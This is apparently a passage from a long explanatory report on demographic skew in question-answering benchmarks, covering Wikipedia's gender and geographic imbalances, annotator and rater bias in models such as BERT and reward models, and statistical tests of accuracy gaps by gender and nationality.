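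The other datasets needed entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to its record in a database. Kraft and colleagues used the program ReFinED and checked its output by hand on 50 random items from each benchmark. ReFinED found 87% of the people, places and things it should have found, but only 63% of its links were correct.

More than a third of the links were therefore wrong, which matters most for questions about invented people. WinoGrande's sentences are mostly about made-up characters with ordinary first names, yet American football player and ice hockey player are among its ten most common male occupations. The program probably matched some characters to famous athletes with the same name. Such a mismatch usually gives the right gender but the wrong occupation, so the audit's results on gender are more reliable than its results on occupation.

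The audit also can't count anyone who is missing from Wikidata. If women are missing more often than men, the audit will exaggerate the gender gap in datasets that needed linking.

### People, religions and places in the questions

Sixteen datasets had more than 30 entries with a gender. All the Wikipedia-based datasets had large gaps in favor of men, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, came closest to balance. People outside the categories of male and female were almost entirely absent.

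HotpotQA had 6,027 entries with a gender, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, but StrategyQA had only 48, which gives a margin of up to 14 points. The true margins are wider if many questions come from the same article. SQuAD's ten most common male occupations include "khan", and its ten most common religions include Tengrism, a Central Asian faith. A few articles about Mongol history probably account for both.

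CommonsenseQA provides the clearest evidence about the makers' habits. Entity linking found only 28 men and five women in it, so Kraft and colleagues searched the questions for gendered words. They found "he", "man" or "his" in 179 questions and "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in only 49. This gap is more than eight standard errors from what would be expected if writers were equally likely to use either group of words. The search may have understated the gap, because it included "her" but not "him".

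A question about a man working on a sculpture would test the same knowledge if it were about a woman. The people in such questions are invented, so the scarcity of famous women in history books can't explain why so few of them are women. But this doesn't show that most of the writers were men. The paper had no demographic information about them, and women may also write "he" by default.

The result for religion rests on less evidence than Kraft and colleagues report. They say Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of 15 datasets, but the published version lists only 13 datasets with enough data on religion, all of which fit the pattern. The total of 15 seems to come from their preprint, which included two datasets they later replaced.

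Christianity is the world's largest religion, so it would normally be in the top three even if a dataset matched the world's population. Islam, the second largest, reached the top three in only three datasets, and Hinduism and Buddhism were even less common, which is more telling than Christianity's high rank. Wikidata also lists many Christian denominations separately, which makes Christianity's lead look smaller than it is.

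Most of the places mentioned in the questions were in North America and Western Europe. The United States made up 56% of the location names in BoolQ and the United Kingdom another 9%. In StrategyQA, the United States made up 31% and the United Kingdom 15%, followed by Brazil and Japan with 4% each. HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions had somewhat more places in South America, Africa and Australia than the other datasets did.

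### From Wikipedia's editors to a benchmark

Kraft and colleagues attribute much of the skew in the encyclopedic datasets to reliance on Wikipedia. Volunteer editors decide which people get an article and what goes in it. Researchers then choose articles for a dataset, and question writers choose facts from them. Crowdworkers used Wikipedia articles to write the questions in HotpotQA and the more than 100,000 questions in SQuAD. The questions in Natural Questions and BoolQ began as real Google searches, so the people who typed them also influenced the content.

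Wikipedia has far more contributors than any crossword. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that it has over 600,000 active users, defined as those who made at least one edit in the past 30 days. The English edition has 45% of these users and about seven million articles.

Most of these editors are men. In the latest published survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, 80% of respondents were men, 14% women and 5% gender diverse, and they could choose more than one category (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives*, 2025). The foundation collected these answers in March and April 2024 (Wikimedia Foundation, *Community Insights*). It sent out a new survey in April 2026 but had not begun the analysis by that June (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Community Insights 2026*). The figures are uncertain, since The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community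 newspaper, found a somewhat more even balance in the unweighted results of another survey.

Wikipedia's biographies are also skewed toward men. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write articles about women, reported that 20.38% of the 2,135,812 biographies in English were about women on June 20, 2026. In March the group had counted 430,722 women among 2,119,863 biographies, so women made up about 29% of the net increase over those three months. But the overall share changes slowly because there are already over two million biographies, and a benchmark from 2016 or 2018 still reflects the older balance.

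Three factors determine how many women a dataset mentions for each man:

W / M = (N_w / N_m) · (a_w / a_m) · (s_w / s_m)

N is the number of people who are important enough for an article, a is the share of them who have one, and s is the average number of questions per article. The subscripts stand for women and men. N depends on history and on who wrote it down, a on Wikipedia's editors, and s on the people who made the dataset. DROP, for example, draws its passages from history articles and summaries of National Football League games. Its makers' choice of source would have produced a large gap between women and men even if Wikipedia had been perfectly balanced.

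### History or the editors?

The main alternative explanation to editor bias is that N_w / N_m is already low, for the same historical reasons that limit the number of famous women available for crossword clues. Wikipedia also requires published sources, which Georgetown University notes have historically left women out. Research cited in *Survival of the Notable* (2024) found that women are only 5% to 10% of the available biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries. Outside Wikipedia, *Biographical articles in scientific literature* analyzed 190,350 articles about people in academic publications and found that the share about women had stayed at around 20% since the 1970s.

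But there is also evidence that editors have applied a stricter standard to women. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, concludes that women and people of color are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. Francesca Tripodi found that editors propose women's biographies for deletion more often than men's, as Fortune reported in *Women's Wikipedia pages are more likely than men's to be nominated* (2021). Researchers who checked Wikipedia against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* found that it was missing a larger share of the women in Britannica than of the men, as *(Weitergeleitet von Journalistin)* (2017) recounts.

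*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) tested less directly whether women have to be more famous than men to get an article. If they do, women with articles should be more famous on average than men with articles, and the paper found that they were. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because averages also depend on how fame is spread within each group, so two groups could face the same standard and still have different averages.

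Some of this may now be out of date. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) describes a study in which David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed all 2,104 women and 3,721 men with tenured or tenure-track posts in biology at major American research universities. The women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely to have one. Reversing the older pattern, the women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men with biographies, although they also had shorter careers.

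A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany found that women in science and technology were more likely than men to have a biography in the German Wikipedia, with no difference in other fields. Earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics had found men about twice as likely as women to have an article, according to PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*. The bias probably varies by field and year, so a single figure for all of Wikipedia would hide those differences. These studies also cover only academics, who are a small part of Wikipedia.

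### Which comparison population is right

Women were 36% of the biology professors. If they were 25% more likely than men to have a biography, they would make up about 41% of the biographies, which is more than their share of biology professors but less than their share of the general population.

Because none of the 30 papers stated an ideal distribution, Kraft and colleagues assumed a uniform one, with each group equally common. They recognized that a dataset with fewer female than male computer scientists may accurately describe the profession, but argued that benchmark makers could still aim for something better than the status quo. An even split is easy to apply to gender, but it is much less clear how to apply one to religion and geography, since giving every religion the same number of questions would be very different from giving every believer the same weight.

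The view at the other extreme is that a dataset should match the historical record. In *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, Koren (2025) looked at lists of the most important topics maintained by Wikipedia's editors. Women were 8% of the people on a list of 110, 10% on a list of 1,955 and 17% on the longest list, of 14,645. Koren extended the trend to estimate that women should be the subjects of roughly 25% of the biographies in an encyclopedia with about two million, but called the exercise "rather pseudo-scientific".

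Readers' interests would give another target for gender balance. *Global gender differences in Wikipedia readership* (2020) found that people read biographies of women nearly half as often as biographies of men, even though there were about eight times as many biographies of men. Biographies of women therefore made up roughly a third of biography reading.

The table divides women's 20.38% share of English biographies by each of these targets. A result below 1 means that women are underrepresented.

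| Comparison | Women's expected share | Actual share ÷ expected share |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 50% | 0.41 |
| Readers' interest | About 33% | 0.6 |
| Koren's estimate | 25% | 0.82 |
| Biographical articles in academic publications | About 20% | 1.0 |
| Longest list of important people | 16.8% | 1.2 |

If Koren's estimate is right, N_w / N_m is one third, and the actual ratio of 0.256 women per man implies that a_w / a_m is about 0.77. Editors would then cover notable women about 23% less often than notable men, and most of the remaining gap would be due to history. But Wikipedia editors compiled the lists behind the estimate. If they tend to overlook important women, the lists underrepresent those women too, and some of the gap attributed to history is actually due to the editors.

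The best target depends on what the benchmark is for. The historical record is a reasonable standard for testing whether a model knows the most famous chemists of the 19th century. What people want to know is more relevant for a chatbot that answers the public's questions. An even split makes the most sense for invented people, as in CommonsenseQA, because there is no record to match. A dataset that matches its target may still have too few questions about a small group to measure how accurately a model answers them.

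### Testing the link from makers to content

Kraft and colleagues say they could not test statistically whether the makers' identities explained the content because records were missing. They note that the researchers' mostly Western affiliations match the focus on Western places and the English language. The affiliations could plausibly explain that focus, but other explanations fit equally well. For example, researchers anywhere who used the English Wikipedia might have ended up with many of the same places.

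Every paper that mentioned annotators' countries pointed to North America. Without annotators from elsewhere to compare them with, even better records could not show whether North Americans write about different places. Annotators' gender presumably did vary, but no paper recorded it.

Researchers from the Allen Institute worked on both WinoGrande, one of the most balanced datasets, and DROP, which features football games. The same institute could produce very different datasets, depending on the source material and on whether anyone checked for bias.

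Wikipedia provides better evidence because it records who made each edit. *Exploring the gender gap in the Spanish Wikipedia*, a 2021 study by Julià Minguillón and colleagues, found that the most active women editors are more likely to write about women, according to StoryData's *Wiki... Women?* This supports a link between who writes and what they write about, but the effect on the whole encyclopedia could be modest. Suppose biographies by women were 20 percentage points more likely to be about a woman than biographies by men. Raising women's share of the writing from 14% to 50% would then increase the share of biographies about women by only about seven points.

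The change in biology seems to have come mainly from organized effort. Of the study's 163 biographies of women created since 2015, members of Women in Red wrote 78, or 48%, and students on university courses wrote another 13. Over roughly the same period, there was little sign of a large change in who edits Wikipedia, and Wiki Education reports no statistically significant recent change in women's share of American editors. Some of the 78 biographies might have appeared anyway, and women may be more common in Women in Red than among editors in general. Still, this resembles the case of *USA Today*'s crossword, where the editor's aims probably mattered as much as the constructors' gender.

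Researchers could separate the influence of a benchmark's question writers from Wikipedia's by giving writers of different backgrounds the same articles and instructions. This would hold the first two factors in the formula constant, so any difference in how often they asked about women would have to come from the writers.

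## Whether models learn the habits of particular question writers

A model that has learned its question writers' habits should do better on new questions by those writers than on questions by other writers. Dividing a dataset at random can hide this difference, because almost everyone who wrote a test question also wrote training questions. An annotator-disjoint split removes the overlap by putting all of a writer's questions in either the training set or the test set.

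Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used such splits in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, an early and clear demonstration of annotator bias. Annotator bias refers to patterns that come from the particular people who wrote a dataset and that a model can exploit. They tested BERT, which Wallace and colleagues later used as the starting point for their crossword encoders.

### A few people wrote most of the questions

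Crowdworkers wrote all three datasets in the study. For OpenBookQA, each worker received a science fact and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, including the wrong options. For CommonsenseQA, workers wrote questions that connected everyday concepts. For MNLI, which is not a question-answering dataset, workers saw a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

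| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by top writer | Share by top five | Equivalent number of equal writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% | 9–12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% | 8–10 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% | 31–67 |

The last column is a way of measuring how concentrated the writing was. If writer i wrote a share sᵢ of the examples, the chance that two randomly chosen examples have the same writer is

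C = Σ sᵢ²

A pool of 1/C people who each wrote the same number of questions would give the same chance. The column shows a range because Geva and colleagues list the shares of only the five most productive writers. By this measure, OpenBookQA's 84 writers were about as varied as 9 to 12 people who each wrote the same amount.

When one person writes a large share of a dataset, that person's habits are easier for a model to learn and more useful for answering the test questions. BERT could train on over a thousand OpenBookQA questions by one person, who in a random split would also have written about a quarter of the test set.

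### Three experiments with BERT

Geva and colleagues began by adding to each question's text a code that identified its writer. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The code contains no information about a question's subject, so it can help only if a writer's questions share something that points to the right answers.

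BERT could often identify the writer without the code. In another experiment, it had to choose between the five most productive writers and "other" from the text alone. The score was F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BERT was scored on the share of its attributions to a writer that were correct and the share of that writer's questions that it found. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, and below 0.5 for all the MNLI writers. The test can't separate wording from subject matter, so BERT may have identified writers partly by their favorite subjects.

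The last experiment used annotator-disjoint splits. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues picked five groups of five people who had written few examples. For each group, they trained BERT on everyone else's examples and tested it on the group's. They compared the results with those from random splits of the same size.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy across the five groups | Average change |
|---|---|---|
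| OpenBookQA | −23.3 to −12.4 points | −16.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 points | −1.1 |
| MNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 points | −0.8 |

The largest drop, 23.3 points, comes from only about 44 questions, and the result varied a lot between runs. But BERT lost at least 12 points on every OpenBookQA group, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The results were less consistent when the test questions all came from one of the most productive writers. On OpenBookQA, the change in score ranged from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 8.2. Some people write easier questions than others, so a model can score higher on an unfamiliar writer's questions even if it has learned nothing about that writer.

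To separate habits from difficulty, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's questions into the training set and removed other questions at random to keep its size constant. For the top OpenBookQA writer, 10% is about 130 questions. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers in both question-answering datasets, whereas a few extra examples should have made little difference if the writers' questions were simply hard. On MNLI the extra examples hardly helped, so the differences between its writers were probably due mostly to difficulty.

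This control is good evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but it does not rule out shared content. A worker may have written several questions about the same science fact, in which case BERT learned the fact as well as the worker's style from the moved questions. Whether BERT learned only the style or both, a random split would overstate how well it answers questions from new people.

Concentration also can't be the only cause. CommonsenseQA was at least as concentrated as OpenBookQA, but BERT did only slightly worse there, on average, on questions from writers it hadn't been trained on. OpenBookQA had half as many questions, so BERT may have had too few examples to learn the task more generally.

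### Guessing the answer without the video

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, found similar habits in TVQA, a set of 152,545 questions about television clips written by 1,413 people. They trained RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, without the clips. It still chose the right one of five answers 48.9% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. With the questions removed as well, it scored 46.6%, so most of the clues were in the answer options.

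They then took the ten most productive writers, trained RoBERTa on nine of them and tested it on the tenth. In nine of the ten cases, accuracy was lower than the 50.6% the model reached when all ten writers appeared in both the training and test sets. The changes ranged from a loss of 20.6 points to a gain of 23.2, with an average loss of 8.2.

These figures mix habits with difficulty, because each compares one person's questions with the average for all ten. A better comparison is between two models tested on the same person's questions, one trained on that person and the other on the remaining nine. Yang and colleagues mention four writers for whom this is possible:

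| Writer tested | Trained on the same writer | Trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% |

The two largest losses in the original comparison were for w24 and w313, but even a model trained on those writers' own questions could barely guess their answers, because the questions were hard to answer without the video. The smallest loss, 1.7 points, was for w14, yet training on w14's own questions raised accuracy by almost 16 points. Evidently only some writers had habits that RoBERTa could exploit, and counting the splits with lower accuracy is a poor way to identify them.

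Crossword clues come with no wrong options, so they don't have this weakness. But a model could still learn that a constructor or editor favors certain answers or kinds of wordplay.

### When no writer dominates

A smaller study suggests that limiting each person's contribution can prevent the problem. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 crowdworkers to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and asked each to write no more than 32, or 2.6% of the total.

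In one study, researchers examined the mental shortcuts workers took when writing questions. They recorded keystrokes and working time, and looked for signs of low effort, such as copying from the passage or always putting the right answer first. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on tests of reflective thinking. Their questions were also easier for models that saw only part of the input, such as the question without the passage.

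Malaviya and colleagues then trained models on three kinds of training sets of equal size. They did this seven times, using six separate signs of shortcuts and one combined measure. The averages across the seven comparisons are:

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the third of workers who used the most shortcuts | 85.1% |
| From randomly chosen workers, tested on other workers | 87.5% |
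| Chosen at random from all workers | 87.5% |

The paper says it replicates the earlier finding about new writers, but in the last two rows a model did just as well on new writers' questions as on a random mix. The limit on each worker's contribution is a plausible reason, though the models and the task also differed from those in 2019.

Training on questions from shortcut-prone workers lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points. Part of this loss may have come from the test questions, which were written by more careful workers and were harder. The type of writer may therefore matter even when no individual dominates the dataset, but the study grouped workers by how they worked, not by demographic group.

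Geva et al. and Yang et al. both recommended annotator-disjoint splits, but not all researchers use them. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reported that studies in a related field, detecting mental-health conditions from social media posts, still don't use them consistently.

### Newer models and human ratings

BERT and RoBERTa are tiny by current standards, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how much today's models would lose. Information about who wrote each question can do little to improve the accuracy of a model that already answers nearly every question in a dataset correctly.

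Newer models can still recognize writers. *Better Call Claude* (2025) found that large language models did surprisingly well at locating changes of author within a document without training for the task. However, the prompt gave the approximate number of authors as three, and the models' training data may have included similar documents.

Most recent evidence on learned habits concerns people who rate text rather than people who write questions. Developers often collect human ratings of a model's responses and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A rater's habits could therefore influence the final model, much as a question writer's habits could influence a model trained on the questions.

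OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that testing a model with the same raters who trained it gives the model an incentive to exploit quirks in the rating process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also from OpenAI, measured the effect by dividing raters into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. It reports accuracies of 72.4% and 69.6%, one for familiar raters and the other for new ones. The labels appear to be reversed, but if the higher figure is for familiar raters, the reward models were only about three points less accurate with new raters.

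In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one with writer codes, using the newer Llama 3. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding a rater's ID to the text made the model considerably better at predicting that person's ratings of new texts. The ID gave practically no benefit for raters the model had not seen in training, which shows that Llama 3 had learned how particular people rate.

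Raters can differ in how they use a scale as well as in what they like. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 for a dataset called PRISM. The method fits a straight line for each rater:

score = αⱼ · r + βⱼ + error

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, αⱼ is how strongly rater j's scores react to it, and βⱼ is how high rater j's scores are in general. To avoid relying too much on a few ratings, the method pulls each person's line toward the average line. The method reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%, but the reward model still picked the response a person preferred 68.3% of the time, the same as before. Raising or stretching someone's scale does not change the order of their preferences, so the gain came from learning how generously people score.

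Some personal patterns may be little more than noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic inconsistency in people's ratings in the PRISM data and a second dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. A few unreliable people can therefore change what a model learns even if they have no stable opinion.

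These tests can be hard to repeat on other data because preference datasets do not reliably include rater IDs, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

### When the question writer is a model

Developers increasingly use language models to write benchmark questions, so a single model may write a whole dataset. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that such benchmarks favor the model that made them. In their translation tests, each model ranked itself first. The bias came partly from how the model graded answers and partly from the style of its questions, which stayed uniform even when the researchers asked for variety. Making the source texts more diverse reduced the bias but did not remove it.

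A model trained on another model's text can also pick up traits that no reader would notice in that text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers prompted a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so it may not occur with other methods.

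### The New Yorker puzzles

Unfamiliar writers may have caused some of the Berkeley crossword solver's errors. Wallace and colleagues tested it on complete puzzles from five publishers and compared it with Dr.Fill, an older program. The table gives the share of puzzles each program filled without a mistake.

| Publisher | Test puzzles | Dr.Fill | Berkeley solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 234 | 70.5% | 81.7% |
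| *Los Angeles Times* | 54 | 81.5% | 92.6% |
| *Newsday* | 52 | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| *The Atlantic* | 46 | 82.6% | 89.1% |
| *The New Yorker* | 22 | 86.4% | 77.2% |

Wallace and colleagues describe their improvement on *The New Yorker* as relatively small, but their figures show a decline. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few clues from the magazine. That would fit the results for OpenBookQA, where BERT did badly on writers whose questions it had not trained on and improved quickly after training on a few of them.

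The evidence is weak, though. The two programs differ by two puzzles out of 22, which could easily be chance, and one wrong letter is enough to spoil a puzzle. *The New Yorker* also has its own editors, house style and small group of constructors. Any of these could matter, or the magazine's puzzles could just suit Dr.Fill. A more direct test would remove most of the *Los Angeles Times* clues from the training data and check whether the solver got worse at that newspaper's puzzles in particular.

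The usual crossword splits can't show whether models learn particular writers' habits either. The Berkeley collection is divided by date, so a constructor who published in both 2019 and 2021 can appear in both the training and test sets. Putting each constructor in only one set would still leave the editor in both. If Will Shortz's office wrote about half of the *New York Times* clues, as he estimated, its share was twice that of the top OpenBookQA writer. With the office counted as one writer, authorship of the newspaper's clues would be at least as concentrated as if four people had each written a quarter of them, however many constructors had bylines.

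### From individuals to groups

The experiments on question writers compare individuals, or people with different working habits. They do not compare women with men, or one ethnic group with another. To see why this matters, suppose that a writer's habits are the sum of two parts:

habits of writer i = average habits of i's group + personal habits of i

An annotator-disjoint split removes the test writers' questions from the training data, but usually leaves in questions by other members of their groups. The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA could therefore have occurred even if every group had the same average habits. Scores could also stay the same on such a split even if nearly all the writers shared a strong habit. A benchmark with only one or two writers per community can't separate personal habits from group habits.

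Researchers could measure the group part by training one model on questions by group A and another on the same number by group B, then testing both on new writers from each group. If a(X, Y) is the accuracy of the model trained on group X when it answers questions by new writers from group Y, the advantage of a matching group is

G = ½ · {[a(A, A) − a(B, A)] + [a(B, B) − a(A, B)]}

Each pair of square brackets compares two models on the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Any general advantage of one training set also cancels out. Repeating the test with people assigned to groups at random would show how large G can get by chance. A lack of records makes the test hard to run, since none of the benchmark papers that Kraft and colleagues reviewed broke down the annotators by gender or ethnicity.

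The closest evidence comes from raters, and it is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues gave Llama 3 each rater's age, gender, race and education. This helped the model predict ratings by people it had seen in training, but mainly those whose combination of traits was unique, so the description worked like an ID. It was almost no help with new raters. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues that found the opposite, with demographic information improving predictions and IDs making them worse.

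Raj tested whether six traits, including age, region and political orientation, explained the differences between raters' lines. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in how high people's scores were overall.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared groups of raters more directly. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Responses from models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than responses from models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White raters' instead of Black raters', raised scores for emotional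 awareness by about 5 points.

All three differences were statistically significant across seven models. But the seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so their agreement does not show that another sample of women and men would give the same result. The main experiment also lacks a comparison between two random groups of raters. The gender result is still plausible, because men rated the same responses as less toxic in a separate analysis that allowed for individual differences. Technical choices mattered more than the raters' gender. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 8.4 points.

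In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) changed the mix of groups instead of separating them. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM raters that matched the US adult population on seven traits, including religion and education. Models trained on the panel's preferences followed a set of principles from a representative group of Americans more closely than models trained on all the raters' preferences. The study used only one panel, so the result could partly reflect who happened to be on it. However, keeping all the raters and giving more weight to underrepresented ones also helped, though less.

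These findings are compatible, because a difference between group averages can be too small to predict one person's ratings and still influence a model trained on thousands of ratings. If Raj's sample were half women and half men, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation, the two groups' averages would differ by about 0.27 standard deviations. Knowing a rater's gender would barely help predict that person's scores, but replacing all the men with women would still shift the overall average by half the gap, or about 0.13 standard deviations.

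## Whether models answer less well about under-represented people

If a dataset has few questions about women or Nigerians, models trained on it might be less accurate on those questions than on others. Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021) looked for such accuracy gaps in four datasets in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*. They found far more questions about men than about women, but little evidence that models did worse on those about women.

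### Who the questions are about

The four datasets were Natural Questions, SQuAD, TriviaQA and one from quiz bowl, a trivia contest whose questions roughly follow an undergraduate curriculum.

Gor and colleagues used Google software to find names and link them to Wikidata. They looked for a person first in the answer, then in the question, then in the title of the source document. The question "what play featuring General Uzi premiered in Lagos in 2001?" counts as being about the writer Wole Soyinka because it came from the page about him. Wikidata listed a gender for over 99% of the people, a profession for over 94% and a nationality for over 93%. Gor and colleagues merged similar labels, such as "poet" and "author", and treated ancient Greece as Greece.

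These are the results for the training sets. The last four columns give shares of the questions about people, and a question can count for both genders.

| Dataset | Questions about people | Men | Women | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32% | 76% | 27% | 60% | 16% |
| Quiz bowl | 58% | 92% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 15% | 88% | 13% | 33% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | 41% | 84% | 21% | 31% | 42% |

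France, Italy and Germany each accounted for 7% to 10% of the quiz bowl questions about people, but less than 2% of those in Natural Questions. Kraft and colleagues later audited a larger group of benchmarks and found the same tilt toward men and Western countries.

Women are 28.7% of the people in Wikidata with a recorded gender, according to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026). The share of women in Natural Questions is close to that, probably because people search for so many entertainers, but the share in quiz bowl is only about a third as large as in Wikidata.

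### Testing for a link with accuracy

Gor and colleagues tested one strong system of the time on the development (validation) set of each of four datasets. All four systems used BERT. Some read a text passage that came with the question, and others searched for one.

To check whether accuracy depended on gender, nationality or profession, they used the chi-squared test. It compares the number of answers observed in each cell of a table (O) with the number expected if the two things were unrelated (E):

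χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A large total is unlikely to arise by chance. Gor and colleagues ran three tests on each dataset, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three and required a p-value below 0.0167.

Nationality had no significant link with accuracy in any dataset. The quiz bowl system got 56% of questions about Dutch people right and 88% of those about Irish people, but those percentages could come from as few as 18 and 16 questions. Profession had a significant link with accuracy in every dataset except SQuAD. Gender had one only in Natural Questions:

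| Person in the question | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 433 | 177 | 71.0% | 0.1 |
| Woman | 161 | 35 | 82.1% | 11.0 |
| Both | 9 | 29 | 23.7% | 42.5 |

The total is 53.55, which has a p-value of about two in a trillion. But most of it comes from the 38 questions that involve both a man and a woman. The system answered 71.4% of all the questions correctly, so the expected number of correct answers in that row is 27.15, and the expected number of wrong ones is 10.85. The row's contribution is

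(9 − 27.15)² / 27.15 + (29 − 10.85)² / 10.85 ≈ 42.5

Fewer than 5% of the questions account for 79% of the chi-squared value. Comparing only men and women lowers the value to about 9.5, which is still significant (p ≈ 0.002), but the difference favors women.

The mixed questions were probably hard because they were ambiguous. The answer key for "who says that which we call a rose", for example, lists both Juliet and William Shakespeare. The huge chi-squared value is therefore very weak evidence of how well the system answered questions about women.

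### Separating gender from other features

Gor and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a question is related to the chance of a correct answer (P) when the other features stay the same:

log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, such as whether the question is about a scientist, and each b is its estimated effect. The ratio P / (1 − P) is the odds of a correct answer. Adding one to x multiplies the odds by e^b.

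For Natural Questions, the number of accepted answers had the strongest effect (b = −1.893 per doubling). Going from one accepted answer to two multiplied the odds of success by about 0.15, which would lower an 80% chance of success to 38%. This fits the low score on the mixed questions.

Questions about scientists had about half the odds of being answered correctly in both Natural Questions and quiz bowl, though the Natural Questions result was only marginally significant (p = 0.067). TriviaQA's system showed no similar drop on science questions. Gor and colleagues suspected that quiz bowl's science questions were harder.

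Gender had no significant effect in this analysis, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a serious disadvantage for questions that mention a woman. The 95% confidence interval for their odds of being answered correctly runs from 41% lower to four times as high.

The most worrying result for under-represented people is that, in quiz bowl, a correct answer was more likely when the people in the question appeared more than twice in the training set. The coefficient (b = 1.922) multiplies the odds of a correct answer by almost seven, which would raise a 30% chance to 75%. Some of this effect may reflect fame, since famous people are easier to find in any source. Still, models could answer less well about a group whose members rarely appear in the training set, even if gender and nationality had no effect of their own.

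### Women scientists and Simpson's paradox

Gor and colleagues warned that women's higher accuracy in Natural Questions came partly from the dataset's focus on entertainment. A group can do better overall while doing worse in every field, which is called Simpson's paradox. It can happen when one group has more questions in the easy fields. These invented numbers show how:

| Field | Women | Men |
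|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 153 of 180 right (85%) | 264 of 300 right (88%) |
| Science | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 165 of 300 right (55%) |
| Total | 163 of 200 right (81.5%) | 429 of 600 right (71.5%) |

The totals are close to the real ones, but here the model does worse on women in both fields. Women have the higher total only because 90% of the questions about them are about entertainers, compared with half of the questions about men.

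The published gender table doesn't show whether this happened in Natural Questions, because it doesn't divide men and women by profession. Only about 40 questions in the development set are about scientists of any gender. Even if women made up the same share of these as of the whole set, only about 11 would be about women, far too few to measure accuracy.

### How large a gap the datasets could reveal

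The other comparisons also had limited power, meaning the chance that a test detects a real difference. SQuAD's development set has 11,873 questions, of which about 1,135 are about people. About 1,080 of these mention a man and 59 mention a woman. If the true accuracy is around 70%, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

SE = √[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/59 + 1/1,080)] ≈ 6.1 percentage points

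At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 17 points (2.8 standard errors). It would miss a 12-point gap half the time and smaller gaps more often. At Gor and colleagues' stricter threshold, the gap would have to be about 20 points for the same 80% chance.

The same calculation for the other datasets, again with 70% accuracy and the usual threshold, gives:

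| Development set | Questions that mention a woman | Gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 59 | 17 points |
| Quiz bowl | 125 | 12 points |
| Natural Questions | 234 | 10 points |
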